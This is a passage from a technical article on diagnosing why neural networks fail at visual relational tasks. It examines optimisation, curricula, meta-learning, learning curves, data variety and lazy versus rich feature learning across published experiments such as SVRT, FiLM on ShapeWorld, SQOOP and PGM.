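| Structured network with hints | 99.8 / 69.3 | 100 / 96.9 | 100 / 99.99 |

With 20,000 images, the first three networks have almost the same test accuracy, but they need different diagnoses. LeNet-5 doesn't fit its training images, so more images are not the obvious remedy. The maxout CNN (whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums) memorises its training images but learns almost nothing that carries over to the test images. The structured network also memorises 20,000 images, but its test accuracy rises by 36 points with 80,000, so it was short of data.

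Training accuracy can be misleading in two situations. The first is when early stopping or penalties on large weights hold it down. Gülçehre and Bengio's ordinary MLP scored only 67% to 74% on its training images, but they note that a large MLP could come close to 100% and still fail the test. An investigator should switch these measures off for this check. The second is when a generator supplies new images throughout training, as in Kim and colleagues' PSVRT runs. The network then has no fixed set to memorise, so chance accuracy shows only that it has not found the rule. Training it repeatedly on a few thousand fixed images would show whether it can fit anything at all.

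### What to vary and what to hold fixed

If training accuracy is at chance, four parts of the procedure are worth changing, one at a time:

- **Learning rate and starting weights.** Both arms of a comparison need a similar search. In one comparison, Gülçehre and Bengio tried 150 settings without hints and 64 with them, so the arm that did worse had the larger search.
- **Length of training.** In an easier version of the pentomino task, where each block came as a code for its shape, orientation and size, a maxout MLP stayed at chance for about 120 iterations and then went on to solve the task. Anyone who had stopped at 100 would have recorded a complete failure.
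- **Order of examples.** The same examples can come in random order or from easy to hard.
- **Algorithm.** A different rule for updating the weights can lead the same network to a different solution.

This test should keep the images, labels, test set and every layer of the network the same. Gülçehre and Bengio's structured network includes a layer that rescales each intermediate output to an average of zero and a standard spread. Without this layer, the network stayed at chance even on its training images. One such network had a test accuracy of 49.9% after 1.58 million images, none of them repeated, while a similar network with rescaling reached 72.5% after 1.05 million. Once the averages and spreads are fixed, the next layer's weights could do the same rescaling, so the layer helped by making training easier. A researcher who introduced such a layer together with a new architecture might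 wrongly credit the architecture with the improvement.

### Hints about intermediate steps

Each pentomino lies within one of the 64 blocks, and the small MLP gives 11 outputs for every block. The hint for a block is its correct label, either one of ten shapes or "empty". The structured network with hints first learns to name the shapes and then to answer the final question from those names.

In another experiment, Gülçehre and Bengio gave the network hints for a single pass through 40,000 images and then trained it on the final label alone. Its test accuracy was 61% after the pass with hints, and within 18 more passes it reached 100% on both the training and the test images. The same network and settings did not generalise as well when training started from random weights and ran for 61 passes without hints. So weights that solve the task existed, and training on the final label alone could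 reach them from a better starting point.

The task can also be learned without hints. A larger structured network reached 93.3% on the test without them, using 80,000 images. Ramapuram and Webb (2018) later solved the task without hints in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, and their reproduction of the original network made progress after more than 1,000 passes.

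Adding hints also means the data are no longer held fixed. Hints add 64 labels to each image, or 2.56 million labels for 40,000 images. The two arms have the same images but very different amounts of information, so we cannot attribute the benefit of hints to easier optimisation alone. Gülçehre and Bengio conclude that hints help the network both fit the training images and generalise from them.

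### FiLM and relational captions

In *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018) studied FiLM, a network that uses the question to rescale image features and is nearly perfect on CLEVR. They trained it to say whether a caption is true of an image, using ShapeWorld, a program that generates captioned images of coloured flat shapes. For each type of caption, they trained FiLM from scratch for 100,000 steps on a separate dataset of 500,000 examples. The test scenes also included numbers of objects and combinations of shape and colour that were absent from training.

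| Type of caption | Example | Validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "There is a red square." | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Logic | "There is a cyan square or a circle is green." | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Numbers | "At least two shapes are green." | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Quantifiers | "More than half the pentagons are red." | 97.7 | 97.0 |
| Spatial relations, two objects per scene | "A square is above a circle." | 85.1 | 61.3 |
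| Relations, more objects | "A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape." | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Implicit relations | "The left circle is blue." | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Superlatives | "The lowermost yellow shape is a circle." | 50.8 | 50.2 |

The relational captions covered position, distance, size, shade, and sameness of shape or colour. Restricting the captions to spatial relations did not help. Kuhnle and colleagues then tried two remedies using the two-object scenes. In the first, they trained FiLM on those scenes for 100,000 steps and then on the relational captions for another 100,000. Accuracy rose sharply at the start and reached about 95%. In the second, they mixed the two datasets in equal parts from the beginning, and accuracy again reached about 95%.

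Mixing was less reliable than pretraining. FiLM stayed at chance with 45% or 60% two-object scenes instead of 50%. It did so too when the relational half included negated relations, although pretraining also worked for these. The failures at 45% and 60% suggest that small changes in the data can determine whether training succeeds. But Kuhnle and colleagues do not mention repeating the runs, so some of the ratios may have failed because of unlucky starting weights.

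The two successes show that FiLM can express these relations. They also count against a shortage of relational examples as the cause of the failures. All runs on mixed data lasted 100,000 steps, so FiLM spent only about half of those steps on relational captions and still learned them. Even if the 95% is an average over both halves of the mixture, accuracy on the relational half was at least 90%.

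The two-object scenes may have taught FiLM what "left of" means, which it could not work out from fuller scenes. This is probably not the whole explanation, because FiLM also learned the relational captions when Kuhnle and colleagues mixed them with captions about existence, logic, numbers and quantifiers, none of which involve those relations. The other captions could have helped by teaching the network to recognise shapes and colours and link them to words, which it needs to do before it can compare objects.

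FiLM also got stuck on a task that didn't involve relations. When objects in the images could overlap, it learned the existence captions but scored only 55.2% on the number captions. Pretraining on existence captions, or mixing them into the training data, solved this too.

The results don't show whether the easier examples help the layers that process the image or the later ones that combine it with the caption. Copying only the pretrained image layers into a fresh network would help distinguish these possibilities. Kuhnle and colleagues also plot validation accuracy but not training accuracy, so FiLM might have memorised some of the relational examples instead of failing to fit them.

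Two of the same researchers later got different results. In *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?*, Kuhnle and Copestake (2019) trained FiLM on spatial captions alone, again with 500,000 examples, and ran each experiment three times. Without pretraining or mixing, FiLM reached about 77% accuracy on explicit captions such as "A square is above a circle" and about 97% on comparative and superlative ones. Most of the remaining errors on explicit captions also seem to come from failing to recognise shapes. FiLM was right about 95% of the time when a caption identified both objects by colour, but only about 66% of the time when it identified both by shape.

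*Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds* (Kuhnle, 2020) suggests that different settings and a newer version of the datasets probably explain some of the discrepancy. The network had also changed, since the later FiLM had three image layers instead of six and a much smaller language module. Objects could overlap in the later images, which usually makes learning harder, so easier images are unlikely to explain the discrepancy. The score of 51% therefore applies to one configuration of FiLM. Training on easier examples let that configuration learn the task, but FiLM does not always need them.

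### Changing only the order

Pretraining on two-object scenes changes both the order of the examples and their content. Solbach and Tsotsos (2025), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design*, came closer to isolating the effect of order. Their network uses a simulated camera to choose where to look from, then judges whether two three-dimensional objects have the same shape. It learns by reinforcement, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

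When the trials came in random order, accuracy was 94.1% with six possible viewpoints but about 50% with 12 or more. Solbach and Tsotsos then arranged the same kinds of trial into 13 lessons, from simple objects to complex ones, with the last lesson covering everything. Accuracy with 12 viewpoints rose to 97.9%. A second lesson plan based the order on people's accuracy on the task. For the medium and hard objects, it began with pairs that differed by a 90-degree rotation instead of pairs in the same orientation. Under this plan, accuracy was 98.1% with 12 viewpoints and 78.6% with 48, where the first plan had failed.

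These averages overstate how reliable the method is. Solbach and Tsotsos trained 12 networks per condition but left out those that failed because they had a bad random start or suddenly lost what they had learned. They also continued training until the reward levelled off, so the conditions differ in training length as well as order. The experiment shows that changing the order can make learning possible, but not how often it does.

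### Meta-learning on the same images

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues changed the training algorithm. They used Kim and colleagues' CNNs, with two, four or six convolutional layers, and ten same-different tasks: SVRT problem 1 and nine of Puebla and Bowers's shape sets. For each task, they generated 1,000 small groups of images, called episodes. Each episode has a support set of 4, 6, 8 or 10 labelled images to learn from and a query set of three images to test what the network learned. If the four support-set sizes are equally common, the episodes contain about 100,000 images in total.

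For ordinary training, Gupta and colleagues pooled all the images and ignored the episodes. For meta-learning, they used an algorithm called MAML, which works as follows:

1. Copy the network with its current starting weights, θ.
2. Adjust the copy by gradient descent on the support set of one episode. This gives the adapted weights φ = θ − α∇L<sub>support</sub>(θ), where L<sub>support</sub> is the error on the support set, ∇ denotes its gradient and α, the learning rate, is 0.01.
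3. Measure the adapted copy's error on the query set, L<sub>query</sub>(φ).
4. Change the original starting weights θ slightly, in the direction that would have made this query error smaller.
5. Repeat with other episodes, switching between tasks.

Ordinary training minimises the network's error with its current weights, whereas MAML minimises its error on new images (the query set) after a few gradient steps on other images (the support set). Gupta and colleagues suggest that this favours abstract features, because details of the particular shapes in the support set seldom help with the query set.

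After ordinary training, average accuracy on new images from the same ten tasks was almost exactly 50% at all three depths. A few combinations of network and task succeeded. For example, the two-layer CNN reached 99% on one shape set. After meta-learning, the six-layer CNN was nearly perfect on all ten tasks, while the two-layer CNN stayed at chance on most of them. Comparing the depths only under ordinary training would have suggested that depth hardly mattered.

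Gupta and colleagues also held out each of the ten tasks in turn, training the six-layer CNN on the other nine and testing it on the one held out. Accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten held-out shape types. It was lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes, but above chance even for lines, where it was lowest. These results refute the claim that such CNNs cannot learn a same-different rule that transfers to new shapes.

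These results are weaker evidence that the algorithm alone made the difference. Gupta and colleagues state that both arms received exactly the same training data, which is true of the images and labels. But each meta-learning episode contains images from only one task, so the meta-learning arm also receives information about which images come from the same task. The other arm lacks this information because its images are pooled across tasks.

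With meta-learning, the network also adapts to a few labelled images of a held-out shape type before it is tested on that type. Suppose a network computes a mismatch score for each pair of shapes. For one type, "same" pairs score 1 and "different" pairs score 3, while for another they score 4 and 6. With a cut-off of 2, the network classifies every pair of the first type correctly, but it labels every pair of the second type "different" and so gets half of them right. A few labelled examples of the second type are enough to move the cut-off to 5. Accuracy on that type would rise from 50% to 100% because the cut-off moved, even though the network still compared shapes in the same way.

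The learning rates also differed, with ordinary training using 0.001 and meta-learning using 0.0001 for the starting weights and 0.01 for the adaptation. Gupta and colleagues do not report a search over rates for ordinary training, or its accuracy on the training images. The ordinary CNNs may have got stuck before they fit the training images, or they may have memorised the images and failed to generalise.

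Several further runs would separate these explanations. Ordinary training at a range of learning rates would show whether 0.001 was simply a bad choice, provided training accuracy is recorded. Giving the ordinarily trained CNN the same labelled examples and adaptation step at test time as the meta-learned CNN would remove that difference between them. Testing the meta-learned starting weights without adaptation would show how much of the rule they already contain.

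*Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) controls for the effect of the episodes, though on other tasks. Its comparison model has a shared layer followed by a separate output layer for each task. The model is trained without episodes, but with the same training signal, optimiser, learning rate and batch size as the meta-learner. A CNN trained this way on the ten same-different tasks would still receive information about which images belong together, but would get no practice in learning from a few examples. If its accuracy also rose well above chance, the grouping of images could account for much of the advantage that Gupta and colleagues attribute to meta-learning.

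## Testing for a shortage of data: amount and variety

If a network fits its training images but fails on new ones, it may have had too few examples, or many that were too similar. Rendering another 100,000 images of the same ten shapes helps with the first problem but not the second. Many experiments change amount and variety together, so a better score on a bigger dataset doesn't show which was lacking.

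### Running and reading a learning curve

To draw a learning curve, an investigator trains the same network from scratch on, for example, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 images and uses the same test set each time. Each training set should contain the smaller ones, and each size needs several random starts and its own learning-rate search. If every network makes 100 passes through its data, one trained on 500 images processes 50,000 images, while one trained on 120,000 processes 12 million. A failure at 500 could then be due to short training rather than a shortage of data. Continuing well past the point where training accuracy levels off reduces this risk.

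A curve that is still rising at the largest training set size, like that of Gülçehre and Bengio's structured network, means the network was short of data. The curve does not show where the rise will end.

A plateau below 100% means that more images of the same kind have stopped helping. It does not prove that the network can't do better, because the images may lack variety, the training procedure may be poor at every training-set size, or accuracy may rise again beyond the largest training set tested.

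Some curves stay at chance and then jump. Near the jump, some random starts succeed and others fail, so the plot should show every run separately instead of an average.

A change to the network or its training can also shift the whole curve to the left, so the network reaches the same accuracy with fewer examples. Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, report a large such shift for MAC, a recurrent network that answers a question in steps. At each step it selects some words of the question, uses them to select part of the image, and updates a memory. Hudson and Manning trained MAC and three earlier models on random subsets of CLEVR's 700,000 training questions.

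| Training questions | MAC accuracy (%) | Best of the three other models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 98.9 | 97.7 |
| 350,000 | 97.6 | 93 |
| 175,000 | 94.3 | 77 |
| 70,000 | 85.5 | 54.9 |

MAC leads by about one point when trained on all the data and by about 31 points when trained on a tenth of it, so the gap in accuracy depends heavily on the amount of training data. Comparing how much data the models need for similar accuracy is more informative. MAC does better with 175,000 questions than any of the other models does with 350,000.

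The results with 70,000 questions also show how easily a shortage of data can be mistaken for an inability to reason. The three other models score between 49.0% and 54.9%, only 2 to 8 points above the 46.8% that an LSTM scores without the images. Yet one of them, FiLM, scores 97.7% with the full dataset.

Small design changes can matter much more when data are scarce. MAC keeps two separate internal states, one for the question and one for the results so far. When Hudson and Manning merged them, accuracy fell by about 5 points with all the data but by 20 points with a tenth of it.

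All these curves use test images of the same kind as the training images, so even a steep rise does not prove that a network has learned the relation. Puebla and Bowers's ResNets did very well on new images in the training style and poorly in several other styles. Detecting this problem requires a second curve, for shapes or combinations that never occur in training. The two curves can move in opposite directions. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization? (2026)* reports that reducing the variety of the training data raised accuracy on familiar combinations, since there were fewer to learn, but lowered it on new ones.

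### How many examples the SVRT tasks need

The most systematic learning curves for relational tasks come from Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning*. They trained ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers separately on each of the 23 SVRT tasks, using 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 120,000 images. They trained every network for 100 passes through its data, so networks given fewer images also got much less training. For each combination, they started from three sets of random weights and kept the network that did best on a validation set, so their figures show what a network can achieve but not how often it does.

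With 500 images, ResNet-50 did well on tasks 2, 3, 4, 8, 10, 11 and 18, all of them spatial. Task 2 asks whether the smaller of two shapes is near the boundary of the larger one. Tasks 9, 12, 15 and 23 were also learnable from 500 images, but only with 152 layers. On task 21, which asks whether one shape is a shifted, rotated and rescaled version of another, ResNets did poorly with 15,000 images but succeeded with 120,000. Vaishnav and colleagues tested no size in between, so the true requirement could be anywhere in that range. A researcher who had stopped at 15,000 might have mistaken the shortage of data for a limit of the architecture. With enough layers and images, ResNets learned all 23 tasks.

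People usually need twenty examples or fewer. In the original SVRT study, 20 people tried each task, and the researchers recorded how many attempts each person needed to begin a run of seven correct answers. The averages range from about 2 to 17, but they exclude everyone who failed. On task 21, 13 people succeeded after an average of 13 attempts, and the other seven failed. On task 6, 12 of the 20 failed. People also have years of visual experience, whereas the ResNets started from random weights, so we can't infer from this comparison how many images a person without that experience would need.

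Vaishnav and colleagues then grouped the tasks by the shape of their learning curves. The main division was again between same-different and spatial tasks, and within each group, tasks that combine several relations tended to need more data. Task 15 was grouped with the spatial tasks, although it requires judging whether four shapes are identical. The researchers suspect that the networks used a shortcut, because four identical shapes form a symmetrical square pattern and four different ones do not. A learning curve that resembles those of another kind of task is a reason to check for a shortcut.

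### What similar savings in data show

In a second experiment, Vaishnav and colleagues tested two versions of an attention module added to ResNet-50. Spatial attention relates locations in the image to one another, while feature-based attention relates the features that the network computes. Spatial attention improved accuracy on every task at all five training-set sizes up to 15,000 images. It helped most on the simpler same-different tasks and the harder spatial ones, particularly with 500 or 1,000 images. Feature-based attention helped most on the two hardest same-different tasks, particularly with 5,000 or 10,000 images. The easiest spatial tasks gained little from either, because the plain network already did well on them.

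In a third experiment, Vaishnav and colleagues tried to separate learning what SVRT images look like from learning the rules. They took 5,000 images from each task, 115,000 in all, shuffled the labels, and trained a ResNet-50 on them. The network could memorise each image's label, and so had to develop features for SVRT shapes, but it could not learn the rules. They then froze its convolutional layers and trained only the final layers on each task with the correct labels. This network consistently did better than one trained from scratch and one with frozen ImageNet features, but on the two hardest tasks even 15,000 further images were not enough.

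For each task, Vaishnav and colleagues measured how the benefits of SVRT pretraining, spatial attention and feature-based attention varied with the amount of data. The pattern for pretraining was more similar to the pattern for spatial attention (a correlation of 0.90 across tasks) than to the pattern for feature-based attention (0.60). They give conflicting interpretations of the similarity to spatial attention, writing in one passage that it suggests spatial attention helps the network learn better features, and in another that it suggests spatial attention helps more with discovering the rule.

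The correlation does not show which of these readings is right, partly because of how it was calculated. Each slope comes from a line fitted to the modified network's accuracy divided by the plain ResNet-50's accuracy at the same training-set size. Suppose that attention and pretraining both give 95% accuracy on every task at every size. On a task where the plain network climbs from 50% to 95%, both ratios fall from 1.9 to 1. On a task where it always scores 95%, both stay at 1. The slopes for attention and pretraining would then agree perfectly across tasks, but only because both are calculated by dividing by the same plain network's scores.

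Even without this problem, two changes can reduce the amount of data a network needs equally but for different reasons. One might supply features that the network would otherwise have to learn, while the other might make the rule easier to find. Pretraining also reduced only the number of correctly labelled images needed, because the network had already processed 115,000 others.

Testing a network with both attention and pretrained features would give better evidence. If the two changes fix the same deficiency, combining them should reduce the data needed only slightly more than either does alone. If they fix different deficiencies, the combination should reduce it considerably more, provided that accuracy can still rise.

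### Varying the combinations while the amount stays fixed

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, used a dataset called SQOOP to test variety separately from amount. Each image contains five randomly placed letters or digits, and each question asks whether one symbol is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 symbols and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. The training questions pair each first symbol with only *k* different second symbols, and the test uses the remaining pairs. Every training set has one million examples, so raising *k* adds new questions but reduces the number of images per question.

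The table gives error rates on unseen pairs for MAC and a neural module network, which processes a question with several small connected networks called modules. In this version, the modules that locate the two symbols must learn which words to use.

| Partners per symbol (*k*) | Different training questions | Images per question (approx.) | MAC error (%) | Module network error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
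| 1 | 144 | 6,900 | 13.7 | 27.2 |
| 2 | 288 | 3,500 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 2,592 | 390 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Increasing the partners from one to two cut the module network's error by about 90%, even though each question had half as many images. Nine of its ten runs with two partners were almost perfect, and the tenth had an error rate of 26%. With one partner, FiLM's error rate was 34.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. It fell below 1% when training covered all 35 partners. A million examples were therefore enough for FiLM to learn the task, but did not make up for missing combinations.

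When each word had only one partner, more images could not have fixed the problem. If every training question that begins with A asks about B, a network can answer without reading the second word, however many examples it is trained on. With two partners, the first word no longer determines the second.

How much variety a network needs also depends on its architecture. Bahdanau and colleagues built a module network in which two modules process the image separately, one for each symbol, and a third combines their results. Trained with one partner per symbol, it was almost perfect on unseen pairs. When they connected the three modules in a chain instead, the network did barely better than chance on unseen pairs, though it learned the task easily when training covered every pair. A network that needs relatively few examples may still need a lot of variety. MAC did better than the other models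 when trained on a tenth of CLEVR, yet with one partner per symbol only 3 of its 15 runs learned to handle new pairs well.

SQOOP's training and test images look alike, so it tests new combinations of words in the question, not unfamiliar shapes. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks (2026)* still uses it to test recombination, but cautions that success covers only simple spatial relations. It also notes that Sort-of-CLEVR's standard test contains no new combinations. A high score on that dataset is therefore not evidence that a network needs little variety in its training data.

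### When 1.2 million puzzles are not enough

The Procedurally Generated Matrices dataset tests models on puzzles that differ from the training puzzles by more than a new pair of words. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, generated 1.2 million training puzzles, each governed by one to four rules. A rule consists of a relation, a type of object and an attribute, such as a progression in the colour of shapes. They made several versions of the dataset, which differ in what is left out of the training puzzles but included in the test puzzles. The results below are for their best model, a version of the relation network. Validation puzzles are of the same kind as the training puzzles, and guessing gives 12.5% accuracy.

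| What is new in the test puzzles | Validation (%) | Test (%) | Test with extra labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the images | 63.0 | 62.6 | 76.9 |
| Colours or sizes between the training values | 79.0 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Pairs of familiar rules | 63.9 | 41.9 | 56.3 |
| Single rules | 63.4 | 19.0 | 20.1 |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Colours or sizes beyond the training values | 69.3 | 17.2 | 15.5 |

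In the last version, called extrapolation, the training puzzles used colours and sizes from the lower half of their range, and the test puzzles used values from the upper half. Accuracy fell by 52 points. More puzzles from the same training generator would not have helped directly, since none would have contained a value from the upper half.

The extra training labels identified the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle's rules. They raised accuracy on new pairs of familiar rules by 14 points. In the extrapolation version, they raised validation accuracy from 69.3% to 93.6%, while test accuracy fell slightly. The validation puzzles were of a familiar kind, so anyone who looked only at that score would have concluded that the network had almost mastered the task.

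Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may fail at extrapolation because it does not correctly perceive values outside its training range, so this result is not clear evidence of a failure with relations. Testing whether the network can identify the colours and sizes in single panels would check this explanation. The result for new pairs of familiar rules is more informative, because each rule appeared in training. Training on 360 of the 400 possible pairs was not enough, since accuracy on the other 40 was still 22 points lower than on familiar pairs.

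The pattern also occurs with photographs. In *V-PROM*, Teney, Wang and colleagues (2019) built similar puzzles from real images. Their standard training set and the set that leaves out certain attributes are almost the same size (103,323 and 103,329 puzzles). All their models did significantly worse when the test required them to generalise to new attributes or combinations.

### Amount and variety in newer work

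Recent experiments mostly support the emphasis on variety. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNet-50 to name two attributes of an object, such as its colour and shape, and tested it on combinations it had not seen. When each attribute had three values, accuracy was 60 to 80 points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones, even with four times as many training images.

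The result of that part of the experiment was almost inevitable, because each value appeared in only one combination. For example, all the squares might be red and all the circles blue. Colour then predicts shape perfectly, so the network cannot learn from the labels whether to use colour or shape to name the shape. As with one partner in SQOOP, the training data do not determine the answers to the test questions.

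The results with more combinations are stronger evidence. When training covered between a quarter and three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the others was about 60% to 80%. When it covered more than three quarters, accuracy exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. These are best-case figures, since Uselis and colleagues used test accuracy to choose which version of each network to keep.

They also found that networks trained on most of the combinations represent an object roughly as a sum, with one part for its colour and one for its shape. A network with such features can handle a blue circle it has never seen, because

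blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square.

They proved that if the features add up exactly in this way and the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough for perfect accuracy on all the other combinations. The networks needed far more than two because they also had to learn the features.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills? (2026)* reports a cleaner comparison for networks that generate images. With the total number of training images fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000, covering more combinations of attributes such as colour and shape raised accuracy on new combinations, while using more images per combination did not. When training covered 75% of the combinations of colour and shape, the networks generated the correct colour and shape for all the others.

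The choice of combinations in the training data matters as well as their number. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks (2026)*, robots trained on 16 of 64 possible tasks, which included every pair of instruction values exactly once, succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at new tasks. Robots trained on all 64 succeeded on 78.6% overall. But *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization (2025)* reports that almost no architecture could generalise to new pairings of shape and size. *COGITAO (2025)* reports that current vision models consistently failed on new combinations of image transformations after training on 100,000 examples.

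Much of this newer evidence concerns naming or drawing an object's attributes, which does not require comparing two objects. The evidence makes a shortage of variety a plausible cause of relational failures, but an investigator still has to test for it on the relation in question. For a same-different task, this means training networks on every combination of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 distinct shapes with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images, then testing each network on both familiar and new shapes. The network was short of examples if accuracy on new shapes rises with the number of images while the shapes stay the same, and short of variety if accuracy rises only with the number of shapes. The number of shapes required depends on both the task and how much training changes the network's features.

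## Testing whether the network changes its features enough

A network may need thousands of shapes to learn a same-different task because its features hardly change during training. An investigator can test for this without collecting new data, by varying a single setting that controls how much the features change.

### How the output scale controls feature learning

Tong and Pehlevan studied this setting, written γ (gamma), in an MLP with one hidden layer. The network's output is

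f(x) = (1 / (γ√*d*)) × [*a*<sub>1</sub> φ(w<sub>1</sub>·x) + *a*<sub>2</sub> φ(w<sub>2</sub>·x) + … + *a*<sub>*m*</sub> φ(w<sub>*m*</sub>·x)],

and a positive output means "same". The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the input, which consists of the *d* numbers for one object followed by the *d* numbers for the other.
- w<sub>*i*</sub> is the list of 2*d* weights leading into hidden unit *i*, and w<sub>*i*</sub>·x is the weighted sum they produce.
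- φ is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The values φ(w<sub>*i*</sub>·x) are the network's features.
- *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the readout weight, which sets how much unit *i* counts towards the answer.
- *m* is the number of hidden units, between 1,024 and 4,096 in these experiments.
- γ is the richness.

Dividing the network's output by a small γ magnifies it, so tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training labels. In this regime, called lazy training, the hidden units stay close to their random start, and training mostly adjusts how their existing features are combined. In rich training, where γ is near 1 or above, the weights must move much further to produce the same output, and the features change with them.

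Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, illustrate the effect with a toy network. In its two-layer version, both layers share a single weight *w*, and the output is (*w*² − 1)/γ. The weight starts at 1, so the output starts at 0. The target output is 1, so training has to raise *w* to √(1 + γ), which is 1.005 for γ = 0.01, 1.41 for γ = 1 and about 10 for γ = 100.

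The learning rate has to change with γ. Halving γ doubles both the gradient and the effect of any weight change on the output, so with the same learning rate, one training step moves the output four times as far. Tong and Pehlevan therefore used a learning rate of γ²α<sub>0</sub> for γ up to 1, where α<sub>0</sub> is a constant chosen for each task. The output then changes at about the same speed for every γ, while the size of each weight change is proportional to γ. Anyone who lowers γ but keeps the old learning rate may see training become unstable and wrongly blame the lazy features.

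Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They proved that if a model's output starts at zero, the distance its weights move in a fixed training time shrinks at least in proportion to γ. When γ is small, the model therefore behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Starting weights and learning rates also affect richness, but Karkada (2024) shows in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* that if every layer of a wide network must train stably and contribute, the only free choice is how far the hidden features move.

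### What rich training builds

Tong and Pehlevan trained their MLP on pairs made from *L* symbols, each a list of *d* random numbers, and tested it only on newly drawn symbols. Half of each hidden unit's weights apply to the first object and half to the second. After rich training, the two halves pointed in the same direction in units with a positive readout weight, which favour "same", and in opposite directions in units with a negative readout weight, which favour "different".

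The trained network was therefore a larger version of the hand-built four-unit network, which classifies every identical pair correctly. As in that network, the "different" units had the larger readout weights, by a factor of about 1.56 on average.

An approximate argument explains how this happens. Each training step adds or subtracts training pairs from the weights of the units they activate. In a "same" unit, training adds identical pairs, so both halves of its weights receive the same symbol and become parallel. In a "different" unit, training subtracts identical pairs and adds different ones. If such a unit responds to a symbol paired with itself, training subtracts that symbol from both halves until the response disappears. Different pairs then push the response back up. The symbol's weights in the two halves therefore keep summing to roughly zero, which makes them opposite.

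Tong and Pehlevan also proved that the weights with the largest average margin have this structure, but only for a simplified network. The margin is how far an output lies on the correct side of the cut-off. The simplified network squares its weighted sums instead of using ReLUs, has fixed readout weights and is given an unlimited number of symbols.

### How many symbols each kind of training needs

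From the same argument, Tong and Pehlevan estimated a rich network's accuracy on new symbols for *L* of 3 or more:

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½ Φ(√[2(*L*² − *L*) / (13(π − 2))]).

Φ(*t*) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below *t*. For *L* = 3, the square root is about 0.90 and Φ is about 0.82, so the predicted accuracy is 91%. For *L* = 5, the square root is about 1.64 and the predicted accuracy is 97%. For *L* = 10, the predicted accuracy exceeds 99.9%.

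The first ½ in the formula stands for the identical pairs, which make up half the test and which the network always gets right. The 13 comes from assuming that the "different" readout weights are 1.5 times as large as the "same" ones. With only two training symbols, the two kinds of readout weight end up equally large, so the network gets just half of the different pairs right, for an accuracy of 75%. The input dimension *d* does not appear in the formula, and in simulations it made no difference to the rich network.

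Lazy networks can learn the task too, because identical and different pairs have different statistics. For example, the sum of all 2*d* input numbers has twice as much variance for identical pairs as for different ones. Tong and Pehlevan proved that the test error of an infinitely wide lazy MLP is at most of order exp(−*L*/*d*²).

The square arises because the signal must exceed the noise. A lazy network in effect compares a new pair with the training pairs. A new identical pair resembles the identical training pairs slightly more than the different ones, by an amount of order 1/*d*. Over *P* independent training pairs, this signal adds up to about *P*/*d*, while the noise from random variation adds up to about √*P*. The signal exceeds the noise once *P* is well above *d*², and the number of symbols needed to make *P* independent pairs is proportional to *P*.

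Suppose 1,000 symbols are enough when *d* = 20, so that *L*/*d*² = 2.5. Keeping this ratio at *d* = 40 takes 4,000 symbols. Fewer might be enough, since the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, but the simulations followed the quadratic pattern. The lazy networks often needed hundreds or thousands of symbols.

The results also held when sameness was only approximate. Tong and Pehlevan added random noise to each object and calculated the best accuracy any method could reach on new symbols. Rich networks reached this accuracy after training on enough symbols, while lazier ones tended to level off below it.

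### From symbols to images

Tong and Pehlevan then trained the same kind of MLP on three image tasks, with six runs per condition. They always tested it on patterns, shapes or classes absent from training.

| Task | Default input | "Same" means | Result of the richest setting (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSVRT | 25 × 25 pixels, two patches on a 5 × 5 grid | Identical pattern | Needed the fewest training patterns; perfect at every image size tested |
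| Pentominoes | 14 × 14 pixels, two shapes on a 2 × 2 grid | Same shape, possibly rotated | Needed the fewest training shapes; somewhat worse on larger images |
| CIFAR-100 | Two 32 × 32 photographs, as features from a pretrained CNN | Same class of object | Worst of all the settings |

Lazier networks needed more patterns or shapes on the first two tasks, and lost more accuracy as the images grew. The rich MLP learned the pentomino task without hints, and Tong and Pehlevan conclude that a sufficiently rich network doesn't need a staged curriculum. But their version of the task is much easier than the original. It places two shapes on a 2 × 2 grid, so there are only six ways to choose the positions, while the original spread three shapes in two sizes over 64 blocks, which allows 41,664. Running the γ sweep on the original images would test the conclusion properly.

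The grid also makes the PSVRT task easier. Two patches on a 5 × 5 grid have 300 possible arrangements, compared with about 200,000 for two 5-pixel patches placed freely in the smallest area that Kim and colleagues used. The reported scores are also the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, so they show what a network can achieve if training stops at the right moment.

### When richer training does worse

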